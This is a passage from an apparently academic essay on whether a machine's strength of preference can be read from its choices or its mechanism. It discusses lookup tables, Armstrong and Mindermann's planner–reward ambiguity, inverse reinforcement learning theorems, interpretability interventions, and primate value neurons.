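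Block replied that his argument needs only a logically possible machine, because he was attacking a view about what intelligence is, and a single conceivable exception refutes a view of that kind. The modest form of the lookup-table argument about preference is even easier to defend. It claims only that complete physical knowledge need not reveal how strong a machine's preferences are, and a chip that anyone could build is a sufficient example, provided that the chip has preferences. Only the stronger claim, that such knowledge can never reveal them, depends on the giant tables, because it compares every evaluator with a table that makes the same choices.

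Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, explains why size might matter even to philosophers. Complexity theory studies how quickly the time and memory needed to solve a problem increase with the size of the problem. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) points out that a table with enough memory can reduce calculation to a minimum, but its size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

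Aaronson describes a reply that several writers have made to John Searle, who argued that a program could pass Turing's test without understanding anything. They agreed that a giant lookup table wouldn't understand its answers, but objected that no such table could fit in the universe, and that a program compact enough to exist would have to represent abstract concepts, learn and reason. On this view, a compact program could have a mind even if a table with the same behaviour had none, because the program is efficient. Aaronson finds the idea extremely interesting but is reluctant to endorse it. He uses the table to make a more limited point, that anyone who says computers can't pass the test must argue that the resources required are too great, since a finite table could in principle pass a test of any fixed length.

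A lookup table for a machine with a long memory would be so large that the engineer has good reason to expect something else inside. But she still may not find strengths of preference. For example, the machine that can face any menu drawn from 1,000 drinks needs a table with 10³⁰¹ rows, but a tiny program can replace it. The program consists of a list of the 1,000 drinks in order of preference and an instruction to pour the first one in stock. It contains no information about how strongly the machine prefers one drink to another.

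A machine that also chooses consistently among lotteries needs more than an ordered list. A short program that handled every lottery over 1,000 drinks would have to contain enough information to determine the ratios between gaps in utility, because those ratios follow from its choices. But it could store this information as a set of thresholds, like the 0.7 in the rule-based program, which would still not provide a unit of utility. Requiring the program to be short therefore guarantees no more information about preference strength than the lottery choices already provided.

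Inefficiency also cannot explain why the small chip would lack preferences, because with three drinks, a table is about as short as the program it replaces. Block argues that anyone who tries to rescue the Turing-style view by adding that an intelligent machine must avoid an exponential search has already conceded his conclusion, because they are judging the machine partly by its internal processing. Similarly, anyone who says that a giant table has no preferences because it is too wasteful can no longer hold that only choices determine preferences.

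### Where the entries came from

Yudkowsky asks how anyone could have gotten a giant lookup table. A table that produces humanlike conversation is extremely improbable, so something must explain why it has those entries.

Suppose someone fills in the original four-row chip by picking a drink at random from each menu. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 ways to do this, and six of them fit a ranking, so the chance of a consistent chip is one in four. For 1,000 drinks offered two at a time, the chance of a consistent table is one in a number with nearly 148,000 digits. If the engineer finds a consistent table of this size, she can be sure that whatever wrote it had an ordering of the drinks.

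In Yudkowsky's case, the obvious explanation is that someone computed the table from a description of a human brain. He compares the table to a mobile phone, which can produce talk about consciousness without being conscious because a person is speaking at the other end. If someone picked the table out of a vast bin of random ones because it sounded human, he argues, the consciousness was in whatever did the picking. He allows that a table which matched a human by pure chance would not be conscious. Block similarly argues that a copy of his machine produced by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as simple.

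If the same is true of preference, the missing strengths may lie in the process that wrote the table. The lottery rows of a chip compiled from the evaluator with 0.65 for cocoa come from that number, and an engineer who knows the chip's history knows about the number.

But it isn't obvious whose preference she has found. Suppose Aunt Bertha adores tea and the programmers who imitate her can't stand it. When their machine types that it would much rather have tea, the strength of feeling behind the sentence is Aunt Bertha's. If a vending machine's manufacturer puts tea first because it earns the most profit, the strength behind the entries is that of the manufacturer's desire for money. The source of the entries might also have no strengths of preference to find, as when it is a program that uses an ordered list.

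Block likens his machine to a two-way radio, since both pass on someone else's intelligence. But he notes that the person at the other end of the radio hears the questions, whereas the programmers never see what the judge types. This difference weakens the comparison with a phone. If Aunt Bertha goes off tea, she can mention it in a phone call, but the tape will keep playing praise for tea until someone records a new one. In this respect the table is more like an old letter. We can learn from a letter how strongly its author felt, but the letter has no feelings. A table's history can likewise explain why it seems to have preferences, and perhaps how strong its author's were, but it doesn't give the table preferences.

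### The case for judging by choices alone

The opposing view is that a system has preferences simply by being disposed to choose consistently. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed a version of this in 1938. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted to define preference in terms of choice, without referring to mental states. On this view, the chip prefers tea to cocoa because it pours tea when both are in stock. Economists have largely not followed Samuelson, and he may later have changed his mind.

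One good argument for the view is that we attribute preferences to people without knowing how their brains work. If neuroscientists discovered that human brains were lookup tables, we would surely not conclude that nobody had ever preferred tea to coffee. Block considers the parallel question about intelligence and isn't sure what he would say. If "intelligence" refers to whatever processing humans turn out to use, that discovery would require him to call his machine intelligent. But he thinks this is no more damaging than asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?", since all the evidence is that human brains don't work that way. This is a fair defence of his claim about actual tables, but it leaves open that a word like "prefer" could have applied to tables if we had been tables ourselves.

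Another argument starts from an evaluator that saves its answers. The first time it is given a menu, it compares its numbers and stores the result in a table, and from then on it looks the answer up. Once it has been given all thirteen menus, it never uses the numbers again. It would be odd to say that it lost its preferences row by row as it filled the table.

Someone who agrees with Block can answer that the evaluator keeps its preferences as long as its stored answers depend on its numbers. For example, the program might clear the stored answers whenever a number changes, so that if a bad batch lowers tea's number, the machine works out its choices again. Similarly, a woman who has ordered tea without thinking for twenty years still prefers it, because she would reconsider if it began to taste foul. The chip's answers stopped depending on the numbers when the manufacturer threw the program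 away. This is a principled way to distinguish the evaluator from the chip, but only for someone who already thinks that causes matter as well as choices.

Block also thought that an older argument had refuted the behaviourist account of desire, which identifies wanting something with being disposed to act in certain ways. Someone who wants an ice cream will still refuse one if she thinks it is made of axle grease, or if she doesn't want to owe anyone a favour. How someone acts on a desire depends on her other mental states, so a list of actions alone can't define the desire. This argument works well against simple accounts of human desire, but less well against a similar account of the chip's preferences, because the chip has no beliefs that could affect its choices.

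### A robot that shoots at blue

Even if Block is right that processing matters, a machine that calculates its behaviour may still lack preferences. Scott Alexander's blog post *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* raises this doubt with a robot that moves forward, scans its surroundings with a camera and measures how blue each part of the image is. It fires a laser wherever the reading exceeds a threshold. To an observer, it seems to want to rid the world of blue objects.

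Alexander then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector casts a blue hologram. The robot shoots at the hologram, to no effect, and ignores the projector. If someone fits its camera with a lens that makes yellow things look blue, it starts shooting at yellow things and doesn't try to remove the lens.

Mistakes like these don't prove that a chooser lacks a goal, since a person could also shoot at a hologram by mistake. But Alexander next imagines giving the robot a module with human-level intelligence that understands holograms but has no influence on the laser. The robot goes on shooting, and Alexander concludes that it is a "behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". The government department that built the robot may have wanted to rid the world of blue, but nothing in the robot's program compares a world with more blue to one with less.

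The robot computes a number that helps cause its behaviour, but the number measures only how blue part of the image is. A value variable has to stand for how good an option is, so this number is not one, though an engineer might mistake it for the strength of the robot's hatred of blue. The vending machine's evaluator is not much more sophisticated. If the engineer swaps the contents of the tea and coffee tanks, the machine will keep pouring coffee from the tank marked "tea" unless it can learn from the result. By a strict standard, it too may have no preference about drinks.

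In the comments on the post, Wei Dai describes a different robot with the same behaviour. It models the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts that its laser will change the colour of any blue cell it hits, and assigns negative utility to blue cells. It also shoots at the hologram, but because it predicts a better outcome if it does. Since the two robots behave the same way, someone who thinks that only Wei Dai's robot has a goal must look inside them to tell which is which. Even then, as he points out, it is unclear what his robot wants, because the real world isn't a grid of coloured cells.

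Alexander's robot would have no strength of preference even if it also had a goal, in the way that a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 20°C even though a candle beside its sensor will fool it. The robot has one response to blue and never gives up anything else to make it, so it has no second preference to compare with the first.

### What remains of the argument

If tables have no preferences, the lookup-table argument loses its example. Its defender can replace the chip with the program that keeps a list of 1,000 drinks in order and pours the first in stock. This program is compact and has the single controlling state that the chip lacks, since moving cocoa to the top of the list makes it pour cocoa whenever cocoa is in stock. It still contains nothing about the size of the gaps between drinks. If a critic objects that the list prefers nothing either, because it doesn't represent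 outcomes, the defender can add a model that predicts which drink each valve will pour and have the machine choose the valve whose predicted drink is highest on the list. That machine pursues an outcome and has only a ranking. The claim that complete physical knowledge need not reveal a strength of preference survives, although in this case probably because there is no strength to reveal.

If consistent choices are enough for a machine to have preferences, the original chip can serve as the example. But then its preferences have no strength beyond what its choices determine, so the engineer has missed nothing about them.

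If a table inherits its preferences from whatever wrote it, the engineer can look for their strength in the table's history. She must then accept that identical chips can differ in how strongly they prefer tea. If a chip came about by chance, she would find no strengths in its history either.

None of this undermines the 0.65 in an evaluator that is still running. The argument applies to that number only if we assume that choices alone determine preferences. Anyone who cites how the chip works as a reason to deny that it prefers tea has already rejected that assumption.

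## Whether the mechanism singles out one set of preferences

An engineer who finds 0.65 in the cocoa register of a running evaluator still has to decide whether to treat that number as what the machine wants and the rest of the program as its way of getting it. If she divided the program differently, she would attribute different wants to the same machine. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer cannot determine how to make this division from an agent's choices alone, however many she sees.

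Their subject was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches an agent, usually a person, and infers what the agent is trying to achieve. Most methods assume that people choose the best action, apart from some random error. But people also make systematic errors. A chess player who falls for the same trap every week doesn't want to lose, but a program that assumed her moves were the best way to get what she wants would conclude that she does. The program has to infer both what she wants and what systematic errors she makes in pursuing it.

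### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann represent what an agent wants with a reward function *R*, which gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner *p*, which contains all of the agent's skill, bias and confusion, turns a reward function into a policy. A planner and a reward function fit a policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. The observer knows the whole policy and how the environment responds to each action, much like an engineer who has the complete lookup table.

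The smallest example is a machine that can go left or right and always goes left. At least three kinds of pair fit it.

| What the planner does | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | 0 | 1 |
| Goes left whatever the rewards are | any number | any number |

A machine that always goes left may want to go left, or it may want to go right and fail every time. It may also follow a fixed rule, in which case it could want anything or nothing. The paper's first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is that a planner can ignore its reward function and produce any policy.

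The mechanism doesn't determine the size of the reward either. A machine that takes the highest reward will go left whether left is worth 1 or 0.01, provided that right is worth 0. With two options, this change only rescales the rewards, but if the planner can be chosen freely, the relative rewards that lotteries seemed to establish are also left open. Suppose coffee is worth 0 and tea is worth 1. If the planner averages rewards by their probabilities, the vending machine's lottery rows imply a reward of about 0.65 for cocoa. If the planner raises each reward to the power 42.9 before averaging, the same rows fit a reward of 0.99, and with a power of 0.0935 they fit 0.01. Luce and Raiffa's worry about caution was a special case of this problem, in which the planner takes the square root of each reward.

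Armstrong and Mindermann distinguish this problem from two milder ones. Rescaling a reward function doesn't change which behaviour is best, so they consider it harmless. An observer who has watched an agent in too few environments can watch it in more, but no amount of watching reveals the planner.

### Preferring the simplest split

Scientists can always find more than one theory that fits their data, and they usually prefer the simpler ones. Oesterheld and Kosoy both measured simplicity by description length and used it to dismiss contrived goals, but they also assumed that a system tends to serve its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner, and ask whether simplicity alone will find the pair of planner and preferences that people would consider reasonable.

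They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Three contrived pairs then do very well:

- a planner that maximises reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent actually does and 0 for everything else
- a planner that minimises reward, with those rewards made negative
- a planner that ignores reward and outputs the agent's policy, with a reward of zero for everything

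Suppose the shortest program that produces a fitting pair is 10,000 bits long (the numbers here are invented). Applying that pair's planner to its reward function gives the policy. A few more instructions can build a planner that returns this policy whatever reward it is given, and pair it with a zero reward. If such additions never take more than *c* = 100 bits, this contrived pair can be written in at most 10,100 bits. The same reasoning applies to the other two contrived pairs, so all three are within *c* bits of the shortest possible length.

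The theorem assumes a programming language in which such conversions are short, but one could design a language that encodes the intended pair as "0" and gives every other pair an enormously long encoding. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

They also prove that the pair (−*p*, −*R*) is within *c* bits of (*p*, *R*). Given any reward function, the planner −*p* does what *p* would do given the negative of that function. The two minus signs cancel, so both pairs produce the same policy. A pair that describes a shy person who wants friends therefore has a counterpart that describes someone who wants to be alone but is bad at achieving it.

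To show that simplicity favours the wrong answer, they also need the intended pair to be much longer than the minimum. This is a conjecture, and their arguments for it are informal. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An intended pair would have to specify how much of each price was bias and how much was a liking for chocolate. They think this information has to come from somewhere else, because the policy contains only the prices and people disagree about what counts as irrational.

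The argument has a gap, because a pair can contain more information than the policy without needing a longer program when the pair is the shortest way to generate the policy. If human behaviour comes from a set of goals and a flawed search for ways to achieve them, the shortest program for the behaviour might contain both. But there would then be a simple way to infer people's biases from their behaviour. Psychologists and economists have long looked for one without success, which is some evidence against this possibility.

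The result about negatives doesn't depend on the conjecture, but it is limited because a small difference in length can still strongly favour one pair. A common way of favouring simplicity halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit, so a difference of 10 bits would favour the shorter pair by 1,024 to 1. The theorem limits the difference in length but doesn't determine which pair is shorter. For the evaluator, "pick the lowest of 0, −0.65 and −1" is two minus signs longer than "pick the highest of 0, 0.65 and 1", but a language that stored values with the opposite sign would make it the shorter one.

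Counting running time as well as length doesn't help much either. A planner that ignores its reward function runs as fast as the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting running time also fails to rule out the other two contrived pairs if the planner can read the code that computes the reward.

They measure the damage from a wrong answer by regret, the reward an agent loses when someone acting for it does less than the best possible. Suppose a helper chooses for the always-left machine, whose true reward is 1 for one direction and −1 for the other. A helper that picks the wrong direction, as it would if it settled on the negative of the true reward, causes a regret of 2, the largest possible. If it can't tell which direction is which, it can toss a coin, and its expected regret is 1 either way. A theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues generalises this by showing that, whatever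 the helper does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst possible. Every reward function fits the policy, so the observer can't rule that one out.

### From the policy to the algorithm

These theorems treat planners and rewards only as functions, so two programs with the same outputs count as one planner. The engineer also knows the program, and an appendix to the paper acknowledges that this might help, using a poker game as an example. Alice holds a full house that only one possible hand could beat, and she calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money, or she may be attracted to him and hope to flatter him by letting him win. The reward functions for these two motives are exact opposites in this hand.

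If Alice's algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above a half, she seems to want the money. If it instead estimates her chance from how confidently Bob is playing and calls when that chance is *below* a half, she seems to want to win Bob over. But Armstrong and Mindermann add that this inference works only if a variable with a name like "P_win" really stands for her chance of winning, and variables in a brain have no names.

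On the AI Alignment Forum, Steven Byrnes asked whether a complete and perfect model of the human brain would help, and guessed that one would also need a function from that model to the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. In a later argument on this issue, Armstrong distinguished knowing an agent's policy from knowing its algorithm with all the labels removed, and both from knowing which parts of the algorithm are its beliefs, its preferences and its procedure for choosing. Many algorithms fit the same policy, and each can be labelled in many ways.

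Suppose the evaluator scores each drink by multiplying a number from one memory block by a number from another, and the machine pours the drink with the highest score. For cocoa the numbers are 0.65 and 1. The engineer might label the first block "beliefs" and the second "preferences", so that the machine gives cocoa a 65 per cent chance of pleasing the customer and values pleasing her at 1. Or the engineer might swap the labels, so that the machine is certain cocoa will please the customer and values pleasing her at 0.65. The product is the same either way, so the wiring diagram fits both labellings. The engineer could also label the whole circuit "procedure for choosing" and put the label "preferences" on a bare piece of wire, which is the fixed rule again.

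The first theorem still applies after she opens the machine. Even if she counts every internal state as part of its output, a planner that ignores its reward and reproduces all those states will fit any reward function. But she can now identify the machine's parts, so she can require that the planner and the reward each correspond to a real part, and that each part behave as its label implies.

This rules out a lot. Beliefs should change quickly in response to evidence, and preferences more slowly. Suppose customers start leaving their cocoa unfinished, a sensor reports this, and the 0.65 falls to 0.3 while the 1 stays the same. If the first block is labeled "beliefs", the machine still wants to please customers and has learned something about them. If the labels are swapped, the sensor report has weakened the machine's preference for cocoa. Only the first account extends easily to other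 evidence and other drinks.

Armstrong agrees that requirements like these rule out some sets of preferences, but argues that someone has to supply them, because the unlabelled algorithm doesn't include the rule that preferences change slowly. The rule can also give unexpected answers. In a machine that learns, cocoa's stored value rises from 0.65 to 0.685 after one good cup. Under the rule, that value looks more like a belief about how good cocoa will be, and the preference lies in whatever made the cup count as good.

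### Changing the number in the register

The engineer can also experiment on the parts. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026), a survey for mathematicians, defines an intervention as replacing the usual mechanism behind one variable with a chosen value and leaving every other mechanism alone. The engineer has already done this to the simple evaluator, which has one register per drink. When she raised cocoa's number from 0.65 to 1.2, the machine switched from tea to cocoa. The table shows what it should have poured under seven readings, all of which fit its original choice of tea.

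| Reading of the machine | Drink after the change |
|---|---|
| It wants to sell the drink with the highest price on its price list | tea |
| It wants nothing and follows a fixed rule that never uses the register | tea |
| It wants each drink as much as the stored number, and picks the best | cocoa |
| It wants each drink 100 times as much as that, and picks the best | cocoa |
| Its wants are the squares of the stored numbers, and it takes square roots before choosing | cocoa |
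| It dislikes each drink by the stored amount, and picks the one it dislikes most | cocoa |
| It wants nothing and follows a fixed rule that does use the register | cocoa |

The switch to cocoa rules out the price list and the rule that never uses the register. No record of the machine's ordinary choices between guaranteed drinks could have ruled out either. The other five readings remain possible, and would remain so after any other change to the register, because under each, the new number amounts to a new want or rule that gives the same choice.

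Inspecting the parts can provide evidence against the square-root reading. This evaluator has no component that squares a number or takes a square root, so the reading adds two operations that cancel out and that the circuit never performs. But the evaluator that stores 0.4225 for cocoa does take a square root, and it holds the result, 0.65, further along the circuit. Both numbers pass the intervention test, though they give different gap ratios. The engineer would have a reason to choose 0.4225 if the pump and the learning rule also read that number directly. If nothing else reads either number, the engineer is only choosing a label.

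Inspection can't easily rule out the reading on which the machine picks what it dislikes most. Whether a component selects the highest or the lowest number depends on how the engineer reads the voltages, since many circuits use a low voltage for 1 and a high voltage for 0. She can reject this reading by assuming that a chooser generally goes for what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call such principles normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as a want or as a rational choice, and observations alone can't establish them. This assumption is easy to accept for a vending machine, but open to serious doubt for an addict or a compulsive gambler, who may regularly do what they least want.

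The engineer can reject the fixed rule that uses the register only by holding that a number which plays the role of a want is a want. Lewis would have agreed that it is. Neither changing the register nor inspecting the machine will distinguish wants equal to the stored numbers from wants a hundred times as strong.

Changing the register also doesn't reveal what its numbers represent. Levine imagines someone connecting a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, and the room gets colder. An engineer who had only adjusted the dial might have thought that the thermostat wanted a warm room. To find out whether it does, she has to change the surroundings and see whether the machine adapts.

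### When several algorithms pass the test

The vending machine is an easy case because its manufacturer put each number in its own register. No one has laid out the parts of a trained neural network, so an investigator has to propose both an algorithm and where in the network it runs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether intervention tests pick out a single explanation. They trained very small networks on logical functions such as "exactly one of these two inputs is on", so they could check every candidate explanation. For each candidate, they altered an intermediate value in the proposed algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and compared the outputs.

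Two different algorithms were tested in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, and both passed perfectly, each in several different places. An investigator who stopped at the first success would have had no reason to think there were others.

How serious this is depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view, on which an explanation only has to let people predict or control the network. Having several explanations does no harm on that view, but it is a problem for measuring strength of preference, because two explanations can match on every choice and intervention and still give different gap ratios, as in the square root example. Méloux and colleagues also mention requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test at once. That might reduce the number of candidates, but their networks are too small to show how many would remain in a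 large one.

The problem gets worse if the investigator may translate freely between the network's activity and the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can then be mapped onto any algorithm, so passing the test means nothing. Most researchers allow only linear translations, which amounts to assuming that networks store information linearly. For the evaluator's register, a linear translation (with an added constant) permits rescaling and a change of sign but not squaring, so the assumption would fix the gap ratio. But the engineer's ratio is then only as good as her reasons for thinking that the machine stores its preferences linearly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise treats passing these tests as necessary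 for a valid interpretation, but not sufficient.

### What the newer theorems take as given

Several theorems recover preferences or beliefs from behaviour, but each avoids the planner problem by assuming part of the answer. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, assume that anyone who knows both the policy and the planner can deduce the reward. A footnote excludes preferences that would not affect action in any conceivable circumstance. If we know that the always-left machine's planner picks the option with the highest reward, we can deduce that left has a higher reward than right. The size of the gap doesn't affect what the machine does, so the footnote excludes the quantity the engineer is looking for.

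Other theorems assume the reward and recover the beliefs. Levine explains one by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, in which an investigator knows an agent's utility function and watches how it responds to many changes in its environment. The agent knows about the changes. If it always does nearly as well as possible, its choices determine an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that matter to its utility. If it always does perfectly, the model is exact, apart from rare coincidences. Richens and Everitt prove this by finding the points at which the agent switches from one action to another, as the engineer did with cocoa and lotteries.

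The proof requires the utility function. The vending machine's lottery choices fit both a machine that uses the stated chances and one that squares them, and the engineer can tell which she has only if she already knows cocoa's utility. Levine notes that recovering a goal and a model together from behaviour alone is impossible in principle without further assumptions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) leaves some of this uncertainty unresolved and examines which actions remain possible for an agent, given all the models of the world it might have.

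Assumptions about how people state preferences matter too. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two of them. Most systems that learn from human judgements show people pairs of short clips and assume that they favour the clip with more reward in it. But if one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall it hasn't yet hit, and the other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape, most people will prefer the escape. A system that counts only the reward within each clip will then infer that scraping a wall is better than driving freely. Knox and colleagues instead assume that people favour the clip with less regret, meaning the one closer to the best possible driving. They prove that unlimited judgements of this kind identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. That is enough to build a good driver,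 but two reward functions with the same best policies can still differ in the size of the gaps between options.

The theorems that come closest to measuring strength assume that an agent chooses at random, with better options exponentially more likely. The chance of picking an option with reward *r* is proportional to exp(*r*/*T*), where *T* sets the amount of noise. If a machine pours tea 80 per cent of the time and cocoa 20 per cent, and *T* is 1, then tea's reward exceeds cocoa's by the natural logarithm of 80/20, which is 1.386. Adding the same constant to both rewards leaves these probabilities unchanged. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that the logarithm of each option's probability is itself a reward function that fits, here −0.223 for tea and −1.609 for cocoa. This is a noisy version of the contrived pair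 that rewards an agent for doing whatever it does. Choosing any other reward function that fits requires a further rule.

Behaviour determines less of the reward when a choice affects later ones. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem that assumes this kind of noise, a known environment and a known discount on later rewards. Suppose that pouring tea leaves the tank low for the next customer, after which someone refills it, and that the machine counts a reward one step later at 0.9 of its value. If we add 0.9 to the reward for pouring tea from a full tank and subtract 1 from the reward for everything the machine does while the tank is low, its behaviour stays the same, because the later loss counts as 0.9 when it chooses. But its immediate preference for tea over cocoa has grown by 0.9. The theorem shows that, under its assumptions, adjustments of this form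 are the only ones that leave behaviour unchanged.

Watching the agent in several environments can help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that if the environments differ enough in how actions lead to new situations, a learned reward will carry over to a new environment even when it isn't the agent's exact reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) applies similar ideas to a game in which one player responds to another. It assumes that the responding player's reward is a weighted sum of known features, but a single fixed pair of policies may still not determine that reward. The paper therefore aims for a reward that yields roughly the same best responses. This reward also need not have the right gaps between options.

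Exponential noise is a convenient guess about the planner when the chooser is a person. For the vending machine, the engineer can open the circuit to check whether it chooses this way, and she can measure *T* directly. But as with the drift-diffusion model, doubling both the rewards and the noise would leave the machine's choices unchanged, so the gap of 1.386 is in units of this machine's own noise.

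## What has been measured in brains

Neuroscientists can record from single cells in a monkey's brain while it chooses between drinks, and some of those cells behave much like the number an engineer might find in a machine's evaluator. These cells are the best physical candidates so far for the strength of an animal's preferences, although nobody has a circuit diagram of a monkey's brain, and it was not designed with a separate register for each drink.

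### Neurons that follow the value of juice

In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value* (2006), Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded neural activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobe just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. The choices showed how much of one juice a monkey would give up for the other. Harvard's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) gives the example of a monkey that usually prefers grape juice to apple. If it chooses one unit of grape over three units of apple half the time, it values one unit of grape as much as three units of apple.

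The recordings revealed three groups of cells. "Offer value" cells fired according to the value of one particular juice on offer, "chosen value" cells according to the value of whichever juice the monkey picked, and "taste" cells according only to which juice it picked. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) reports that these three variables explained the cells' activity better than many others, including the difference in value between the two juices. So the region seems to represent a value for each juice, as an evaluator does, rather than the difference between those values.

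A single cell's firing can match a monkey's behaviour quite well. In *Choices, Values and Neurons*, Padoa-Schioppa (2010) describes a chosen value cell in a monkey that treated one unit of juice A as worth 3.2 units of juice B. The cell's firing rose 3.0 (± 1.4) times as steeply with the amount of A the monkey chose as with the amount of B.

The figure of 3.2 depends on the assumption that value rises in proportion to the amount of juice. If value instead rises with the square root of the amount, a monkey that is indifferent between one unit of grape and three of apple values a unit of grape only √3, or about 1.7, times as much as a unit of apple. On either assumption it will also be indifferent between two units of grape and six of apple, so further choices of this kind can't show which assumption is right. Firing rates rise in roughly a straight line with the amount of juice, which is some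 evidence for the first assumption, but only if the rest of the brain uses the rates without transforming them. The same problem arose with the evaluator that stored 0.4225 for cocoa and took its square root before averaging.

These cells respond to more than the amount of liquid. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe an experiment by Watson and Platt in which male macaques gave up some juice to look at pictures of females, and orbitofrontal activity followed the value this trade-off implied. In other experiments, the activity also reflected how likely a reward was, how long the monkey had to wait for it and how hard it had to work.

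A cell that tracks the value of apple juice does so in the same way whether the alternative is grape juice or water. If every juice keeps the same value from one menu to the next, the monkey, like an evaluator, can't choose in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex seems to make such circles more likely. In a study by Camille and colleagues, which Padoa-Schioppa and Cai also describe, people chose between combinations of foods, and those with this damage chose in a circle significantly more often than matched controls.

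### Dopamine and gambles

A monkey's choices among gambles can show whether the tenth drop of juice is worth as much to it as the first, if we adopt the convention that a gamble is worth the average of what its prizes are worth. Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, used such choices to measure how two monkeys' utility depended on the amount of reward.

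Suppose, with invented amounts, that a monkey is indifferent between 0.35 millilitres of juice for certain and a coin toss between 0.1 and 0.5 millilitres. The coin toss yields 0.3 millilitres on average, so the monkey is giving up juice to gamble. Because it is indifferent, the step from 0.35 to 0.5 must be worth as much to it as the longer step from 0.1 to 0.35. Stauffer and colleagues found that their monkeys sought risk in this way when the rewards were small and avoided it when they were larger. The utility curves estimated from these choices also predicted how much certain reward the monkeys would accept in place of new gambles.

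The researchers then examined neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* explains that these neurons respond to the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. The vending machine used the same kind of difference to revise its estimate for cocoa. The monkeys' dopamine responses at the moment of reward followed the curved utility functions that the researchers had derived from the choices.

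The dopamine signal follows the monkey's utility curve even when the reward arrives, after the monkey has made its choice. This is some evidence that lottery utilities reflect more than an attitude to risk. If each extra drop of juice were worth the same to the monkey and only its taste for gambling bent the curve, we would expect a signal of value to rise in a straight line with the amount of juice. The monkey's attitude to risk could affect the dopamine signal too, but it would then have to affect how the brain registers rewards as well as how it chooses between gambles.

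The zero point of the dopamine signal, where the neurons neither speed up nor slow down, marks what the animal expected, and it moves as those expectations change. The neurons don't respond to a fully expected reward, however good it is. If a monkey has come to expect grape juice, its dopamine neurons don't respond when it gets some, and they fire less when it gets a less valuable juice. The scale is also lopsided, because firing can slow only until it stops, which leaves less room to register disappointments than pleasant surprises.

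### Range adaptation

The values people and animals choose between vary enormously. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai give the example of someone who sometimes chooses between ice creams and sometimes between cars. A neuron's firing rate has an upper limit, so if the neuron used one fixed scale for both choices, its rate would barely differ from one ice cream to another.

In 2009 Padoa-Schioppa reported that value cells instead rescale to the values on offer, which neuroscientists call range adaptation. An offer value cell's firing rate *r* is roughly

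*r* = *c*₀ + Δ*r* × *V*/Δ*V*

where *c*₀ is the rate when the juice on offer is worth nothing, *V* is the juice's value, Δ*V* is the range of values in that session and Δ*r* is the range of the cell's firing rates. The range of values can change between sessions, but the range of firing rates stays about the same. In 937 responses from offer value cells, he found no significant difference in the range of firing as the range of values varied from 2 to 10.

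The table shows an invented cell that fires 5 times a second for a value of zero and 15 times a second for the best offer of the session.

| Value of the juice on offer | Spikes per second, values from 0 to 2 | Spikes per second, values from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 15 | 7 |
| 10 | not offered | 15 |

Fifteen spikes per second therefore means a value of 2 in one session and 10 in the other. An observer who knows the range of values in each session can convert between the two, but she has to express both ranges in some unit, such as the value of a drop of apple juice to this monkey. The conversion preserves the ratios between differences in value within one monkey, but it doesn't provide a unit shared between monkeys. If the same kind of cell fires at its maximum in two monkeys, this shows only that each is looking at the best offer available to it.

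Range adaptation also affects how to tell whether these cells hold quantities or just a ranking. In 1999 Tremblay and Schultz published results suggesting that orbitofrontal neurons registered which of two rewards a monkey preferred. With only two rewards, a ranking and an adapted quantity can look the same, because in both cases the better reward produces the highest firing rate and the worse one the lowest. With several amounts of juice, cells that hold quantities should also fire at intermediate rates that reflect the sizes of the gaps in value, as offer value cells do. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai conclude that adapted quantities are also the best interpretation of the 1999 results.

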